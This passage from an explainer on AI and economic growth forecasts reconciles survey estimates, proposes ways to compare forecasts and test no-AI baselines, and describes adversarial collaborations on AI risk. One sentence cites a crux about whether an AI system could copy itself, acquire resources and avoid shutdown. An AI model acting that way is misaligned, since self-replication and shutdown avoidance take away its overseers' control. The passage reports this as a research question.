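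If that baseline is the 2026 edition, it already includes CBO's 0.1-point boost from AI, so the calculation measures only growth beyond that boost. Andrews and Farboodi also find little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US government default. That price should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer, but its movements were mostly similar to those around random dates.

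## Reconciling estimates that disagree

The economists in the 2026 survey expect growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the world economy grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Forecasters whose estimates differ this much may disagree about how capable AI will become, how capable AI affects an economy, or how fast the economy would grow without it. They can often find the source of their disagreement even if neither persuades the other.

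### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mostly about AI, and Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) argues that most academic forecasts, including those of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, assume no further growth in AI's capabilities. In GATE, by contrast, AI automates most tasks within two decades. Two models with such different assumptions would give very different results even if their economics were the same.

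They reached the opposite conclusion from their own survey by splitting up the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the growth forecasts. If you pick an AI scenario at random using the forecasters' probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range, the result varies for four reasons. Forecasters are unsure which scenario will occur and how fast the economy would grow in it, and they disagree about both.

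Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. The table compares this pair with the real respondents.

| Source of variance in GDP growth | Imaginary pair | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
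|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the variance among real respondents comes from each respondent's own uncertainty. Their disagreements are almost entirely about growth in a given scenario, whereas the imaginary pair disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is.

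Disagreement about probabilities matters only if growth differs between the scenarios. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7 and 20 percent. Economists expect growth to 2030 to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it, so that 13-point range changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth under rapid progress differ much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

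#### Limits of the decomposition

Karger and colleagues cap growth forecasts at 10 percent a year so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. Suppose two forecasters both expect 30 percent growth with rapid AI progress and 2 percent without it, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. Their average growth forecasts are 4.8 and 13.2 percent. With the cap, they are 2.8 and 5.2 percent, so most of the gap, which comes from their disagreement about AI, disappears. The cap can also hide disagreement about economics, because a forecast of 10 percent counts the same as one of 30. It affects many answers, since about a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10 percent or more in 2050 under rapid progress.

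The sample may also be missing people who expect explosive growth, for whom the probability of rapid progress matters most. Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and only 2 came from a list of especially prominent economists. The researchers drew about 2,200 names from AI companies, some of them duplicates, and ended up with 27 usable responses.

Another problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who agree about that year may still expect very different AI in 2050. The decomposition counts this as disagreement about economic effects. The scenarios also combine progress in software with progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. The researchers think such differences explain little of the result.

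The separate expert panel from February 2026 supports their conclusion, at least for economists and for the years to 2030. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast was 2.5 percent in both.

Cunningham and the survey could both be right, because they compare different people. Different assumptions about AI explain much of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's, but economists who have read the same description of AI disagree mostly about its effects. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, shows how large that disagreement can be. They agree on a definition of explosive growth, but if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

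### A procedure for comparing two estimates

Two forecasters who want to find the source of their disagreement can work through five steps:

1. Convert both estimates to the same outcome, region and horizon.
2. Measure both against the same comparison path.
3. Agree on a description of what AI can do and when.
4. Exchange the remaining inputs one at a time.
5. Attribute whatever difference is left to particular mechanisms.

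Converting estimates to the same units can remove much of a disagreement. Cunningham's compendium lists an effect of 2.5 percentage points a year from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs. But the BIS economists also assume that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. The higher figure comes from their model, in which this makes GDP almost 30 percent larger after ten years.

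Different time horizons can be just as misleading. Economists at the IMF expect AI to raise productivity in Europe by about 1 percent over five years, while Acemoglu expects at most 0.71 percent in the United States over ten. Both use almost the same figures for the share of tasks affected, adoption and cost savings, and they mostly disagree about how soon the gains arrive. The European estimate is nearly three times as large per year but only about 40 percent larger in total.

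The description of AI should cover robots as well as software, and give costs and dates. Otherwise one forecaster may imagine a cheap system that runs factories and the other an expensive one that writes reports.

When inputs are multiplied together, the effect of replacing one depends on the order in which they are replaced, as it did with Acemoglu's inputs and Aghion and Bunel's. Taking logarithms avoids this because it turns multiplication into addition. The share of tasks affected then explains 47 percent of the gap between the two estimates, the share of those done with AI 33 percent, the cost saving 17 percent and the labour share 3 percent.

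Mechanisms are easier to tell apart if each forecaster says what their mechanism would change besides growth. If slow diffusion holds growth back, few firms will be using AI for much of their work. If bottlenecks hold it back, firms will use AI heavily, but spending will shift towards tasks AI can't do. Strong research feedback should make technology improve faster and faster. Forecasters with a model can also switch off one mechanism at a time and see how much the gap between their estimates shrinks.

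### Economists and AI experts on 2050

The survey's figures for US growth in 2045–49 are already in the same units. The table gives average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| | Economists | AI experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | −0.5 points |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | −1.5 points |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | +2.1 points |
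| Growth under slow progress | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Growth under moderate progress | 2.8% | 4.0% | +1.2 points |
| Growth under rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | +1.8 points |
| Unconditional growth forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | +0.5 points |

The 1.8-point difference under rapid progress doesn't depend on the scenario probabilities, because both groups assume that rapid progress happens. If slow progress is the comparison path, rapid progress adds 1.5 points to growth according to the economists and 2.7 according to the AI experts. They therefore disagree by 1.2 points about the effect of faster progress, and the other 0.6 points come from their different forecasts for slow progress.

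To split the difference in overall growth, we can weight each group's three growth forecasts by its probabilities. This gives 2.59 percent for the economists and 3.68 percent for the AI experts, a gap of 1.09 points. We can then exchange the probabilities:

- Economists' growth forecasts with AI experts' probabilities: 2.61 percent
- AI experts' growth forecasts with economists' probabilities: 3.64 percent

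Differences in the growth forecasts account for 1.05 to 1.07 points of the gap, and differences in the probabilities account for the remaining 0.02 to 0.04, depending on which are adjusted first. More than half of the gap comes from the moderate scenario. The groups disagree most about growth under rapid progress, but both consider that scenario unlikely, so it contributes less to the gap.

#### Why the medians do not add up

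The gap between the groups' unconditional medians is only 0.5 points, about half of the 1.09 calculated above. As noted earlier, medians don't have to add up. Suppose three consistent forecasters consider two scenarios equally likely:

| Forecaster | Growth under slower progress | Growth under rapid progress | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 4% |
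| Median | 3% | 5% | 3% |

Averaging the two scenario medians gives 4 percent, but the median overall forecast is 3 percent.

The same thing can happen within one person's forecast, because the survey asked for each person's median. Someone who sees an 84 percent chance of growth near 2.5 percent and a 16 percent chance of 10 percent has an average forecast of 3.7 percent but a median close to 2.5 percent. Researchers with the individual answers should therefore do the exchange for each pair of forecasters, or compare group averages, which do add up.

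The medians are also imprecise. For growth under rapid progress, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 4.0 percent for the economists and from 3.5 to 7.0 percent for the AI experts, so the true difference between the groups could be much smaller or larger than 1.8 points.

#### Looking for the mechanism

Other answers in the survey are clues to the mechanism. Under rapid progress, economists expect workers to use generative AI for 62 percent of their hours in 2050, and AI experts expect 60 percent, so the two groups seem to agree about how widely people will use AI. Both also expect TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, so the AI experts are not counting on stronger research feedback to raise it.

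That leaves labour and capital. Economists expect labour to receive 45 percent of income and AI experts expect 40 percent. If total hours of work stay constant, the growth-accounting identity gives the growth rate of capital that each forecast requires:

- Economists: (3.5 − 2.5) ÷ 0.55 = 1.8 percent a year
- AI experts: (5.3 − 2.5) ÷ 0.60 = 4.7 percent a year

Faster growth of capital accounts for about 1.6 of the 1.8 points, and capital's larger share of income accounts for the rest. This fits the models in which machines replace workers.

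The economists' figures imply that capital would grow only half as fast as output, which is odd. If capital kept pace, TFP growth of 2.5 percent would produce output growth of 5.6 percent, slightly more than the AI experts expect. Economists may think investment will lag, or they may have answered the questions on TFP and GDP without checking that their answers were consistent. A follow-up question about investment could settle this and might remove much of the disagreement. The calculation is only suggestive, since it combines medians from slightly different sets of people. The groups' forecasts of labour productivity growth, for example, differ by only 1 point.

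### Structured exchanges between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped to run the 2026 survey, held one with 22 participants in April and May 2023 and described it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The collaboration followed a 2022 forecasting tournament that revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute).

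The participants concerned about AI, all specialists, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

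Neither group moved much towards the other. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. A summary on the blog Ethical Psychology reasonably concludes that the disagreement did not arise because one group lacked information or had never heard the other's arguments. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, presents the study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

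The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. These effects included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights how seriously some sceptics take this longer-term risk. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore have been about when the harm would occur. The same could be true of disagreement about growth. Moll and Imas reject double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years, but say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100.

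A collaboration on growth could use the same kind of crux. Suppose an optimist expects growth of 8 percent in 2035 and a sceptic expects 2.5 percent. Their crux could be whether TFP will grow by more than 2 percent a year from 2027 to 2029.

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it does | 75% | 10% | – |
| Growth forecast for 2035 if it does | 9% | 5.2% | 3.8 points |
| Growth forecast for 2035 if it does not | 5% | 2.2% | 2.8 points |
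| Growth forecast today | 8% | 2.5% | 5.5 points |

This is a good crux because either answer would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. If both sides would keep their forecasts whatever happened to TFP, they should look for another question. They should also publish their conditional forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its *adversarial-collab* data, so that others can check later whether they changed their minds as promised.

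Few adversarial collaborations end with one side conceding. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said that nobody's had, and 41 percent said the answer was complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory holds. That result would be valuable to growth forecasters, because bottlenecks may dominate in one decade and fast automation in another.

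### Testing a path that never occurs

No one will observe American GDP in 2035 without AI, but the method used to project it also produces predictions about things that people will observe.

#### Registering the projection

Forecasters should publish their projection of the economy without transformative AI, with its code and data, before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can choose a baseline afterwards that gives the effect they expected. Average American productivity growth ranges from 1.3 to 2.4 percent a year depending on the historical window, so the choice of window can change the estimated effect on growth by as much as 1.1 percentage points a year.

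Forecasters should also register which industries and countries they expect to use little AI, and how they will treat a recession or a war in the analysis. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, so forecasters need to register which release of the data will count.

#### Industries and countries with little AI

A projection of growth without AI should be roughly right wherever people hardly use AI. Suppose a forecaster projects that, without AI, productivity would grow 1.0 percent a year in industries that use little AI and 2.0 percent in those that use a lot. The actual rates are 1.4 and 3.5 percent, so the projections were too low by 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points. If the 0.4-point gap is an error that affected both groups equally, AI added 1.1 points to growth in the industries that use it heavily, rather than the full 1.5.

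If AI caused part of the 0.4 points, the correction removes too much, which is the missing intercept problem again. Countries with little AI raise the same problem, and a method that works there may not work for the United States. Still, if a method's projections fail badly in those countries, forecasters have little reason to trust it elsewhere.

#### Scoring intermediate indicators

Forecasters can learn from evidence that arrives before 2050. AI Frontiers traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions and argues that each implies predictions people can already test. The survey by Karger and colleagues includes several suitable indicators for 2030. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

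| Indicator | Recent level | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Labour productivity growth per year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

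AI use and electricity distinguish the scenarios far better than GDP does, because both are about three times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. GDP growth of 3 percent would be unsurprising in any scenario, since the economists' 80 percent range under rapid progress runs from 1.2 to 5.5 percent. If AI use reaches 24 percent of working hours and productivity growth stays at 2 percent, the economists will have been right that AI would be widely used but wrong about the effect.

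A scoring rule turns such comparisons into numbers. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave an event a 20 percent chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it does not. One score is weak evidence of anyone's skill, so forecasters should register predictions for many industries and countries. Even then, a single recession could worsen hundreds of scores at once.

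#### Backtesting on the computer boom

Forecasters can also test their methods on the 1990s by using only data available in 1995 to project the American economy without a computer boom, then comparing the projection with what happened. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s. The economists in their study expect AI to add roughly half as much by 2030 and about the same by 2050.

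GDP alone would be a weak test. If yearly growth fluctuates around its trend by 2 points, as in the earlier example, the five-year average has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is larger than the estimated effect of the boom. The choice of baseline matters just as much. American productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1987 to 1995 but by 2.2 percent a year over the whole period since 1948, and that 0.7-point difference could erase the estimated effect or double it.

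Testing industry by industry is more informative. If the method works, its errors for 1995 to 2000 should average about zero in industries that used few computers, and actual productivity should exceed the projection mainly in industries that made computers or used many of them. Like the economy without AI, the economy without computers can't be observed, so the 0.65 points are themselves an estimate and can't be treated as the correct answer.

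Forecasters today also know how the 1990s turned out, and can adjust a method until it finds the boom. They should choose the method first and then apply it to several periods, including years with no new technology of similar importance, when it should find no effect. They should also test it on technologies that disappointed, such as supersonic passenger flight, because a method that predicts a boom from every promising invention would pass the computer test but be useless for AI.
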